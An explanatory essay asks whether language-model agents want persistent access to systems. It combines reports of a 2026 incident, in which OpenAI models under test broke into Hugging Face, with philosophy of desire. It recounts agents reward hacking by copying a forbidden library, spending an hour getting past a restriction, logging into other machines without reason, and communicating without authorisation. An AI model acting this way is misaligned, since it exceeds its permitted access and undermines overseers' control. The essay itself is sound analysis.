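# Do language-model agents want persistent access to systems? Executing logic, pursuing goals and what agent runs show

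## What is a language-model agent, and what is persistent access?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) in a loop with software tools. The model takes an action, receives the result and then acts again. Companies use agents to write code, do research and test the security of computer systems, sometimes for days without anyone watching. A few agents have broken into systems their operators did not intend them to access, created accounts that remained after the work ended, or kept working on tasks they could not solve.

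People disagree about whether an agent that leaves itself a way back into a system wants access to that system. Those who say it doesn't argue that the agent only executes logic, and that people describe it as wanting things because they are used to describing each other that way.

The argument intensified in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, said in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* that "it isn't that the AI wanted to hack something". Humans had built a test that rewarded reaching an objective, and had underestimated how the models might reach it. Daniel Hulme, who runs an AI safety company, said more bluntly in the same article that "Models don't have intent". Yet the article also states that the models "simply wanted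 to find out more information", which suggests that the word "want" is hard to avoid.

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport proposes a mechanism for the "only executes" view. Training makes a language model produce text that could plausibly have appeared in its training data, and other software turns that text into actions. If someone requests a plan for breaking into a test server, a plan for stealing the test's answers may be just as plausible, and the model lacks a reliable understanding of the human norm that rules it out. On this account, the behaviour is erratic and can be explained without a hidden agenda.

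Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts Buckley's facts but objects to the reassurance Buckley draws from them. The models kept the objective OpenAI gave them, but the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that causes a catastrophe by pursuing an order to make paperclips, also keeps its objective. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, took a position between the two, telling Fortune (2026) that the system never deviated from the goal people had set but followed it in an unexpected way. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task, so "it did what it was told" isn't quite right either.

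None of these people claims that the models wanted access for its own sake. Buckley, Haggstrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh all describe a system pursuing its task, and differ mostly over how alarming that is. Only Newport tries to explain the behaviour without saying that the system pursues anything. The dispute therefore involves at least two questions that depend on how an agent works: whether its behaviour is directed at any outcome, and whether access is that outcome or only a step towards another one.

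### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. Suppose a user asks Codex to update a sales report. The harness, meaning the software, system prompt and tools around the model, first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions; a list of available tools; a description of what the agent may read, change or connect to; the current folder; and finally the user's request.

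The model receives this text as tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and generates more tokens. Its output is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to use a tool with particular inputs, for instance to open a file. The model cannot open the file itself, so the harness opens it, appends the contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which generates its next output. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message without a tool call and control returns to the user.

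Codex sends everything the model needs with each request and does not rely on the server to store the conversation. At step fifty, the model works from what the harness sends at that step and from its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output. The weights normally stay fixed while the agent works. Engineers call the material the model receives its context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model.

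Context has a maximum size, called the context window, and long tasks can exceed it. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces a conversation that passes a certain length with a shorter list of items. Compaction can lose information, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that it is difficult to know in advance which tokens later steps will need. Separately, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work. If an agent breaks a rule on the second day of a task, it may be overriding the rule, or the rule may no longer have much influence on its output, and these possibilities call for different explanations.

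### What ends with a run, and what stays

A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first prompt until the agent stops, together with the record of that work. When the run ends, the loop ends, and no background process remains that could regain access to the system unless the agent or its operator has set one up.

Agents have limited continuity, and it comes mostly from stored text. In the system Anthropic describes, a log outside the harness records every event. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last entry, so nothing inside the old harness has to be preserved. Less carries over between sessions. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Developers therefore have the agent write notes or a task list to a file, which it reads at the start of the next session. Some set-ups provide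 much more. Sankaranarayanan, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) gave agents persistent memory, email accounts and file systems in a live laboratory environment during a two-week exercise to find their failures.

An agent's effects on the world can also outlast it. A file stays where the agent saved it, and an account stays open until somebody closes it. But the run that creates an account may never use it again, and a later run can benefit only if it learns from a note, a log or its own searching that the account exists. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that left notes in outside systems, usually as a form of external memory, and other agents that came across them. The agent that comes back may share only its weights and a text file with the one that left, and sometimes has a different task, so it can be misleading to say that an agent "leaves itself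 a way back".

### Reward, reward hacking and chain of thought

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The score is called the reward, though the model doesn't get anything it can keep or use.

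Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI illustrates it with a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a more recent case, in which an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it into its submission. The copy earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

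A chain of thought is the text a model writes as reasoning before it acts or answers. In the library case, the agent questioned in its chain of thought whether the copying was allowed, then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." Such passages can suggest an agent's goals, but they are model output like any other, so we need further evidence to show that the written reasoning produced the action.

The library case does not quite fit Newport's account. OpenAI found that cheating of this kind rose over the training runs that contributed to the July intrusion. We would expect that rise if training reinforced whatever scored well, but not if the model were only imitating plausible text. Newport mentions the later training but treats it as a rough adjustment, useful for setting a chatbot's tone or blocking obviously dangerous answers. It seems to do more than that to agents, though whether the result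 should be called a goal is a separate question.

### Persistent access

Persistent access to a system is access that continues after a restart, a password change or the end of a session. Security practitioners call it persistence. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, lists Persistence as a tactic and defines it as the techniques adversaries use to keep access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". One listed technique is creating a new account, which can keep working after defenders close the original way in.

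Intruders value persistent access because most of their aims take time to achieve. Kaspersky's *Persistence*, an entry in the security company's encyclopedia, mentions long-term spying, theft of data and money, and use of the victim's devices for the attacker's own purposes. Some intruders also sell their access to others. *Advanced persistent threat*, a definition from the US standards agency NIST, describes a skilled, well-resourced, long-term intruder whose typical aims include getting into position to steal information or disrupt an organisation later. In all of these cases access is an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps to achieve something else, rather than a final goal, pursued for its own sake.

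MITRE's definition begins with the words "The adversary is trying to maintain their foothold", so the tactic is defined partly by purpose. An administrator who creates an account for a new colleague performs much the same operation as an intruder who creates one for later use. A log entry can show that the account exists and still works, but classifying it under Persistence adds a claim about why it was made. That claim is usually safe when the intruder is human, but it is the point in dispute when an agent created the account.

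### Perseverance

AI companies often use "persistence" to mean continuing to work on a task despite failure, which is different from persistent access and better called perseverance. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, while a newer one, built for long tasks, often kept trying. During one internal evaluation, the newer model spent an hour getting past a restriction to post its result to a public code repository, a step where earlier models had given up. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, use the word in the same way when they call the main model in the July intrusion "highly-persistent".

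NIST's definition of the human intruder includes both senses of "persistent", since the intruder establishes a lasting presence and also pursues its objectives repeatedly, adapting when defenders resist. People who do one tend to do the other, because someone who means to keep trying for months needs a way back in. An agent can easily do one without the other. The model that worked for an hour ended up with a published result and, as far as OpenAI reported, no lasting access to anything. An agent could also create a permanent account on its first attempt, finish its task a minute later and never return. Evidence that an agent rarely gives up is therefore not evidence that it seeks persistent access, even when a headline uses the same word for both.

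### A script and an agent

A company might have an account called "reports" on its sales database, and a maintenance script that checks every night whether the account exists and creates it if it doesn't. If an administrator deletes the account on Monday, the script will have recreated it by Tuesday morning.

In another version of this case, an agent replaces the script. A user has told the agent to keep the weekly sales report up to date and has given it permission to manage accounts. When it goes to fetch the figures, it finds its account missing and creates a new one. The database log looks the same as before, with one deletion and one new account.

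"It only executes logic" is true of both the script, which runs a few lines of code, and the agent, which runs a harness and a very large amount of arithmetic. Both also restored their access after an interruption, though the script will probably do so more reliably. Changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it would help to distinguish them. The table compares the script's response to four changes with what one would expect from an agent whose objective is the report and from an agent whose objective is to keep its access. An objective here is the outcome towards which behaviour is directed, whether or not the agent has feelings.

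| Change | Script | Agent directed at the report | Agent directed at access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures also appear in a shared folder | Recreates the account | Uses the folder and leaves the account deleted | Recreates the account |
| The user cancels the report | Recreates the account | Stops | Recreates the account |
| The figures move to another system; the old account still works | Does nothing | Follows the figures | Holds on to the old account |
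| The database refuses new accounts | Fails the same way every night | Looks for the figures elsewhere, or tells the user | Looks for another way into the database |

The shared folder is probably the most useful of these tests, because it removes the need for the account while leaving the task intact. If an agent recreates the account anyway, it has done something the report does not explain. But an earlier run could have left a note reading "always recreate the account if missing", in which case the agent is behaving much like the script, except that the rule is in its context instead of in code. Someone would have to read the model's input before drawing any conclusion.

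A different kind of test is to leave a message saying that the administrator deleted the account on purpose. The script will ignore the message. An agent may ask the user what to do, or it may go ahead anyway. Going ahead would show that the agent disregards a limit, as Hobbhahn said of the July models, but it would not show which outcome the agent was trying to achieve.

An observer needs to run each of these tests many times and measure rates, because language models generate their output partly at random. Given the same prompt, an agent may create a new account on one run and politely ask a question on the next. The tests also show which outcome the behaviour tracks only across the changes tried. A programmer could add a branch to the script for every row of the table, until it matched the report-directed agent on all four.

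OpenAI describes a real episode that somewhat resembles the case of the deleted account. A model noticed that a previously live resource was missing. It began exploring, logged into other machines under its owner's name, and tried but failed to enter some belonging to other employees, all "without a good reason to do so". It may have been searching for the missing resource, for a substitute, or for nothing in particular. Restoring the resource partway through and watching whether the exploration stopped would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

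## What would it take for a machine to want something?

Suppose an agent recreates its deleted database account only when the weekly report requires it. An observer could say with some confidence that the agent's behaviour depends on the report. Whether the agent also wants the report depends on what wanting is.

The everyday meaning of "want" does little to answer this question. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* explains that the word first meant lacking something, then needing it, and came to mean desiring it only in the eighteenth century. People still say that a motor wants a tune-up, or that a cat wants in. Philosophers and engineers have proposed more exact accounts, which range from some that a thermostat meets to others that require a living body.

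### Purpose as feedback

During World War II the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a goal.

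In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wrote that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". By negative feedback they meant that a machine receives signals from its goal while it acts, and that these signals restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot. A torpedo that keeps correcting its course towards a ship has negative feedback, but a machine that cannot detect light and that someone has aimed at a lamp does not, even if it hits the lamp every time.

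A thermostat is the usual example of a machine with a purpose, in the sense that it acts to reduce an error. If the target is 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the error is three degrees, and the heater runs until the error reaches zero. The script that checks every night for a missing "reports" account also has a purpose in this sense, with a missing account as its error. So does an agent that reads the result of each action before taking the next. But we can't use this definition to tell whether an agent's purpose is to produce the report or to have access unless we already know which signal it treats as the error.

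Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, called the 1943 essay "highly original and provocative" before criticising it. Another philosopher, Israel Scheffler, later raised the problem of the missing goal. Someone may spend all evening searching the house for a key that fell down a drain that morning. The search has a purpose, even though no signal comes from the key. Some of the OpenAI agents in July 2026 were in a similar position because their tasks had no solution. The obvious fix is to say that something inside the searcher represents the goal and guides the search, whether or not the goal exists. Most later accounts of desire are attempts to explain what that something is, or what justifies assuming it is there.

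### Thermostats and the intentional stance

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that engineers are sometimes right to say that a machine believes, intends or wants something, so long as they do so "conservatively", and that they sometimes need such words to describe the machine's state. When the philosopher John Searle asked him what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold and that it is at the right temperature (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2024). A programmer's summary, *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (gigasquid, 2012), adds that the thermostat's only goal is for the room to be OK.

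McCarthy thought that ascribing wants to a machine is worthwhile when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Doing so is most straightforward for a machine whose workings we know completely, such as a thermostat, and most useful for one whose workings we know only in part. Language-model agents belong to the second group, since engineers can read all of a model's weights and still be unable to work out from them what it will do next.

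Searle replied with the Chinese room. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese characters. The answers are convincing, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that following formal rules isn't enough for a mind, because mental states have content, meaning that they are about something. If Searle is right, the thermostat's "too cold" is only our label for the position of a switch. McCarthy preferred to take mental qualities one at a time and ask when each is useful to ascribe. He thought that if we put most human qualities into the definition of a mind, we would conclude that no machine has one and lose the help that ordinary psychology gives us in understanding machines.

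Daniel Dennett developed the idea of useful ascription into a theory. In *True Believers* (1981) he distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its physical make-up. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Few people could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or code, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules.

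Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in great variety. This doesn't give desires to everything. A lectern doesn't qualify, because we can predict nothing new about it by saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still is the best way to do so. A thermostat is a borderline case, and Dennett thought that no sharp line separates it from us.

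The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted on the July agents in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, said that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". William James considered a similar comparison in 1890, between iron filings drawn to a magnet and Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card is placed in front of the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo looks for a way round a wall that separates him from Juliet. Water in a hollow behaves like the filings, staying there even if a short climb would let it run to the sea. An agent that loses its account and then looks for the sales figures in a shared folder is more like Romeo in this respect. Seth may still be right that code produces everything the agent does, but the comparison with water leaves out the search for another route, which is what makes people speak of goals.

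### Desire as a disposition

Many philosophers distinguish desires from beliefs by their direction of fit. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list, which is like a belief, doesn't match what is in the basket, he should correct the list. If the shopper's list, which is like a desire, doesn't match, he should change what is in the basket.

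Michael Smith made this more precise in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). A belief that *p*, where *p* is a state of affairs such as "the report is up to date", tends to disappear when its owner perceives that *p* is false, whereas a desire that *p* tends to persist and to dispose its owner to bring *p* about. This definition doesn't refer to feeling, so a machine could meet it.

An agent comes fairly close to wanting something. Suppose its context contains the instruction "keep the weekly sales report up to date". When a tool result shows that the report is out of date, the instruction remains and the model's outputs change in ways that tend to update the report. The state that produces this behavior is partly in the weights and partly in a line of text that a user typed. If compaction removes that line, the agent may lose the disposition to update the report, so we may have to ascribe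 the desire (if it is one) to the model together with its context. People can also lose desires by forgetting them, but human desires aren't usually stored as written text.

Critics of this account have questioned both whether a desire requires a disposition to act and whether such a disposition is enough. Galen Strawson imagined creatures rooted to the ground that hope for sunshine but can't affect the weather or even try to. If such creatures are possible, a desire doesn't require a disposition to act. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good about radios being on. He has the disposition, but it seems odd to say that he wants the radios on, at least in the sense that would make his behaviour reasonable. It is at least as odd to say that the script that recreates its account every night wants the account.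 An agent that keeps access no task needs might be another example, and we would then have to decide whether it wants access for its own sake or has a habit.

### Reward and second-order desires

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) observes that desires usually come with a tendency to act, pleasure when things go well, and reward learning. Schroeder argues that reward learning makes something a desire, and that action and pleasure are normally effects of the desire. On this theory, wanting something for its own sake means that one's mind treats it as a reward. Representing the outcome contributes to a signal that strengthens the ways of thinking and acting that led to it. In humans, Schroeder identifies this signal with the release of dopamine in certain parts of the brain. Strawson's rooted creatures could therefore have desires, and the radio man might lack the relevant one.

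Schroeder's theory does not imply that a language model trained with reward wants reward. In training, the signal usually comes from a grader outside the model, and it changes the weights whether or not the model represents the outcome that the grader scored. During an ordinary run the weights stay fixed, so success strengthens nothing. Perhaps the whole training system, including the grader, comes closer to having a desire than the agent that people later use. It is reasonable to doubt that learning matters this much, though. If a drug stopped a woman's reward learning for an afternoon, we would probably still say that she wanted her lunch. A defender of Schroeder could answer that she keeps the capacity for such learning and that the drug only blocks it. That answer isn't obviously available for a model whose weights nobody intends to change again.

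Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) sets a higher standard for being a person than for wanting something. It describes two addicts who take the same drug. One hates the addiction and wants a different desire to determine what they do. The other doesn't care which desire does, and follows the strongest. Frankfurt calls the second addict a wanton, and counts animals and very young children as wantons too. Wantons have desires, but they lack second-order volitions, his term for desires about which desire should move them to act.

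An agent can easily write the kind of sentence people use to express second-order volitions. The agent that copied a software library questioned whether copying was allowed and then went ahead. A person who did this might be showing weakness of will. To say the same of the agent, we would need to know whether the doubt ever changes what it does, which we could test by comparing runs with and without the written doubt. If it never did, the agent would be at most a wanton. But Frankfurt's distinction doesn't support the claim that agents want nothing, because a wanton still has many first-order desires.

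### Feeling and the living body

Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, says that AI systems have no "emotional register, or wants or needs" because they consist of computer code and are not sentient, a view many people hold without argument. This assumes that wanting requires feeling. But a woman in dreamless sleep feels nothing and still wants to pass her exam on Friday, so a more plausible version of the assumption is that only something capable of feeling can want anything.

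Other writers trace feeling to life. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, stresses that software can be copied, reset and repeated endlessly, while an organism changes irreversibly and has no backup. Belrose, who used to research the inner workings of AI systems, once assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI could be conscious, but abandoned that view because every theory of AI consciousness seemed to lead to absurd conclusions.

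The most detailed account for our purposes comes from Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed for the Quanta Magazine article *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*. Di Paolo belongs to the enactive school, which begins with the living cell. A cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It must let nutrients in, but if it opens itself too far, it stops being a separate thing. Because it has to keep managing this conflict to exist, some conditions are good for it and others are bad. According to the enactivists, concern about outcomes begins there, and more complex creatures have more complex forms of it.

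Di Paolo allows that an artefact could qualify. He imagines a robot whose skills weaken when it doesn't use them and whose parts overheat when it does. It needs those skills to restore its energy and temperature. Such a robot might respond to a request by asking whether the job could wait until tomorrow. A language-model agent has nothing comparable at stake. Its weights don't decay if it writes the wrong words, and its operator can start the same model again after a failed run.

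### Five cases

The table applies these accounts to the nightly script, a thermostat, a chess engine, a language-model agent and an adult human. Several entries are judgement calls, especially in the agent's column.

| What wanting (or purpose) requires | Script | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language-model agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the board | Yes, through tool results | Yes |
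| A description in terms of wants that is useful | Hardly; the code is short | Allowed, but rarely needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable and varied prediction from the intentional stance | No | Barely | Yes, but only about chess | Often, with lapses | Yes |
| A disposition to bring about what the state represents | Very thin | Very thin | Yes, within the game | Yes, while the goal stays in context | Yes |
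| Reward learning | No | No | Not during play | Not while the weights are fixed | Yes |
| Caring which desire moves one (Frankfurt's test for persons, not for wanting) | No | No | No | It writes such text; the effect on action is uncertain | Usually |
| Capacity for feeling | No | No | No | No good evidence | Yes |
| A living body, or something organised like one | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The agent differs from the chess engine mainly in breadth. With the intentional stance, we can predict only the engine's moves, whereas an agent can use a folder, a database or a message to a colleague for the same end. People who agree on all the facts about an agent can still disagree about whether it wants anything, possibly because they are relying on different rows of the table.

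### Does executing logic rule out wanting?

The argument "It only executes logic, so it wants nothing" is missing a premise. We can grant that arithmetic on the weights and the input, together with the harness's code, produces everything the agent does. The conclusion follows only if we also assume that anything that only executes logic wants nothing.

A complete mechanical description of a machine wouldn't show that it wants nothing. Neurons presumably have such a description too, even if nobody has written it down, and people want things. Frankish (2024) argues similarly in *What are large language models doing* that our own utterances also come from neural mechanisms of some sort, so the existence of a mechanism can't be what separates genuine conversation from mechanical output. He asks instead whether the speaker speaks for a reason.

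A mechanical description and a goal description can both be true of the same event. A strip of metal bent and closed a circuit, and the thermostat turned on the heating because the room was below its target. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* defends this compatibility in general. It argues that one part of the old idea of a final cause is consistent with the accepted rules of science, and it links that part to the negative feedback loop. Similarly, a long series of multiplications produced the agent's request to open the shared folder, and the agent opened the folder because the figures were there. The goal description also implies that if the figures had been somewhere else, a different series of multiplications would probably have produced a different request.

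Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she types an order for 500 shares. But they would miss something real if they didn't see that she could have typed the order differently, or phoned it in, with the same effect on the market. This pattern exists whether or not a particular observer needs it to make predictions.

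So a defender of the argument needs a premise that applies to computers and not to brains. Searle's claim that formal rules have no content is one possibility. I think the best one comes from the enactivists and concerns whether a system has anything at stake.

 

A system wants something only if outcomes can be good or bad for it, and running a program isn't enough to make them so. If nothing else about the agent makes outcomes good or bad for it, the agent wants nothing.

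This argument is valid, and it doesn't imply that humans want nothing, because humans have stakes. The premise requires only that whoever wants something be a creature for whom some things go well or badly, so it allows for people wanting things that will never affect them, such as a stranger's recovery from an illness. *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?* (Crane, 2026) also supports the argument by distinguishing a simulation of a mind from a replica of one. A program that simulates a storm doesn't make anything wet, and a program that simulates a creature with needs may likewise have no needs.

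Functionalists will reject the premise about stakes. They hold that the right organisation is enough for mental states, whatever the material, so they think a program organised that way would have wants, not just simulate them. Crane objects that this assumes what is in dispute. That seems right, but the premise about stakes is just as disputed, so a critic can't take it for granted either.

The argument no longer depends on whether the agent executes logic, because Di Paolo's robot might run on software and still have a stake, and a simple machine without software would have none. Even if the premise is true, it rules out only wants that involve a stake. The agent's behaviour could still be directed at keeping an account open, and the account's owner would need to know whether it is.

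### Does successful prediction show wanting?

The opposite inference, from "we can predict the agent by saying that it wants the answer" to "it really wants the answer", is doubtful because a description can be useful without being literally true. We find it useful to say that a virus wants to spread, or that depression wants its victims to stay at home, but few people take either literally. Such language may also be useful for describing the July intrusion. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that it is "extremely hard" to talk about the intrusion without anthropomorphising language. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose essay on the intrusion Olson criticises, defended the language of intention and motivation, arguing that the behaviour is difficult to make sense of without it.

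Ned Block gave the best-known counterexample in 1981, a hypothetical machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its next line. It would be far too large to build, but it could hold a conversation as well as a person, and the intentional stance would predict its behaviour equally well. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. If he is right, the same is probably true of desire, and we would have to look inside an agent before deciding what it wants.

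Dennett's defenders can reply that no such machine could exist in our universe, and that anything compact enough to exist must produce varied and sensible behaviour in some cleverer way. This reply is decent for practical purposes, because a language model is far too small to store an answer to every situation. When it copes with a new one, it must be doing something more general than looking up a stored answer. That gives us some reason to expect internal states that represent goals, but we can't infer from it what those states are.

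People can also infer too much from a useful description. If a colleague wanted a document badly enough to break into an office for it, we could guess that he would be relieved to get it, would worry about being caught and would remember the episode next week. We can't safely make any of these guesses about an agent. We may predict very accurately that it will try another route even if it lacks most of what we normally associate with wanting.

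### Interpretationism and what ChatGPT wants

According to interpretationism, the theory behind Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this theory, there is no gap between prediction and desire. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply it to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*.

An interpretationist first has to decide which system to interpret. The weights alone do nothing, a single conversation acts only briefly, and an agent with its harness and notes may act for days. The interpreter then collects the system's dispositions, which include what it would do in situations that never arise as well as what it has done, and looks for the combination of beliefs and desires that would make those dispositions reasonable. A good interpretation fits the behaviour, doesn't need a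 new desire for every new action, and rules out enough to be informative. The claim that ChatGPT wants to do whatever it does is uninformative because it would fit any behaviour.

One candidate for what a chatbot wants is to predict the next token, since that was the goal of its first stage of training. But a system that wanted its text to be predictable and could choose what to write might repeat one easy word forever, which chatbots seldom do. A second candidate is that the chatbot wants to help the user within certain limits. This explains a great deal, including why it answers the question a user evidently meant despite a typo, and why it refuses some requests. It explains less well why the chatbot sometimes flatters a user or invents a reference, unless we assume that it also has false beliefs or wants approval. A third candidate is that the chatbot plays a character and the wants belong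 to the character, which raises questions about training as well as interpretation.

For an interpretationist, whether a system wants something depends largely on how stable its behaviour is. If a small change in wording makes the system refuse a request it would otherwise help with, an interpreter must either find a belief that explains the change or accept that the system has no settled desire on that point. Two interpretations may also fit all the system's dispositions equally well. Many interpretationists would then say that there is no fact about which desire it has, whereas someone who identifies desires with particular internal states would say that there is a fact we haven't found.

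Related work by both philosophers shows how widely the theory might apply. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that language models, like photocopiers, only transmit what people have written. They think this view doesn't easily explain cases in which a model invents a name for a new thing and uses it to refer to that thing. Beliefs, desires and intentions would explain such cases, and an interpretationist can attribute them to the model without claiming that it is conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They find the case for representations fairly strong, but the evidence for stable dispositions inconclusive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, go further and argue that many theories of mental states, together with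 leading theories of wellbeing, imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the starting point. They argue that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. Lederman and Mahowald reason in roughly the opposite direction. They start with a model's words, which seem to refer to things, and work back to the attitudes that would explain how. Readers who find it obvious that a chatbot's sentences mean something will probably prefer Lederman and Mahowald's approach, though the meaning might also come from the people whose writing the model learned from.

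Tests can remove an agent's need for a database account while leaving its task in place. According to interpretationism, the results, together with everything else the agent would do, settle what it wants rather than merely providing clues to a hidden desire. If the agent keeps the account across every change that makes the account useless for the report, an interpretationist has good reason to say that it wants access. A follower of Schroeder or Di Paolo would accept the same results and still ask whether the agent wants anything.

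### Wanting and long tasks

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based an influential argument on behaviour alone in his 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. He says an AI wants an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings.

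Soares argues that we shouldn't expect AI to become very good at long tasks without also showing the pattern he calls wanting. Someone building a new kind of engine, for example, can't write down all the steps in advance, because suppliers fail, parts break and early ideas turn out to be wrong. To finish, they have to notice each surprise, work out what it changes and adjust their plan to reach the same result. A system that can do this reliably already shows the pattern. Soares adds that the outcome a system steers towards need not be the one its developers trained it to reach.

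Critics often cite chess engines, which make excellent long-term plans but do nothing to save the game if an opponent tips over the board or refuses to move. Either an engine doesn't want to win, in which case long-term planning is possible without wanting, or it does, in which case knowing that a system wants something seems to tell us little about what it will do in the wider world. Soares's defenders can reply that the engine has only ever dealt with board positions, so it couldn't register an overturned board as an obstacle, whereas an agent that works through a computer can register far more of what might stop it. I expect this reply to grow stronger as agents work in more varied settings, but it implies that a want affects a system's behavior only in a certain range of situations, and that we have to discover that range separately.

 

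A different critic might accept the correlation but question what follows from it. An agent may work around every obstacle to producing a report while someone wants the report, and stop at once when the user cancels it. Its wanting would then be as strong as the task needs and would last no longer than the task. Soares's argument gives us reason to expect steering, but we need further evidence to know where the steering leads and whether an instruction can end it. OpenAI's observation that a model built for long tasks kept trying where earlier models had stopped fits the correlation, but it doesn't show that the model wanted anything beyond its task.

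### The public dispute of 2026

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, publicly changed his mind about machine wants. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls a recorded conversation in January 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us all. He now describes his arguments from that period as little more than "level-1 arguments", the kind that come to mind first and already have standard answers.

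Gowers's new position rests on a definition. By wants he means, in a passage that Cheung quotes, "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the aims result from training. He explicitly sets aside "subjectively felt urges". Cheung summarises his reasoning about extinction as a product of three probabilities:

P(doom) = P(A | K, W) × P(K | W) × P(W)

Here W stands for the claim that AI wants things, K for the claim that one of the things it wants is our deaths, and A for the claim that it is able to kill us. Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%", citing the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. This is hard to dispute under his definition of wanting, but that definition also makes W a modest claim, so nearly all the disagreement about danger is about K and A. Cheung adds that a model trained with a reward wants the reward in this sense. That doesn't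 follow, because training may have given the model some other aim that happened to earn reward.

A year earlier, Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) had questioned whether we should reason about AI in this way, as though it had agency and preferences. The post responds to the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but it doesn't accuse them of believing that computers have desires. Questioning the reasoning is better than objecting to the word "want", because someone who reasons this way may expect an AI to be more consistent than it is.

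The argument over language intensified in the autumn of 2026, when Patel published an essay on the July intrusion. Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports that the essay told the story as an epic about three successive "civilizations" of agents. According to Olson, Patel speculated about the frustration the agents "felt", called the end of an agent's run a form of "death" and compared one agent to Alexander the Great. Olson replied that OpenAI's own explanation (reward hacking, extreme persistence on difficult tasks and unauthorised communication) requires neither loyalty nor fear of death. She also objected that talk of rogue agents and conspiracies makes it easy to forget that OpenAI was to blame for failing to act on warning signs it had noticed months earlier.

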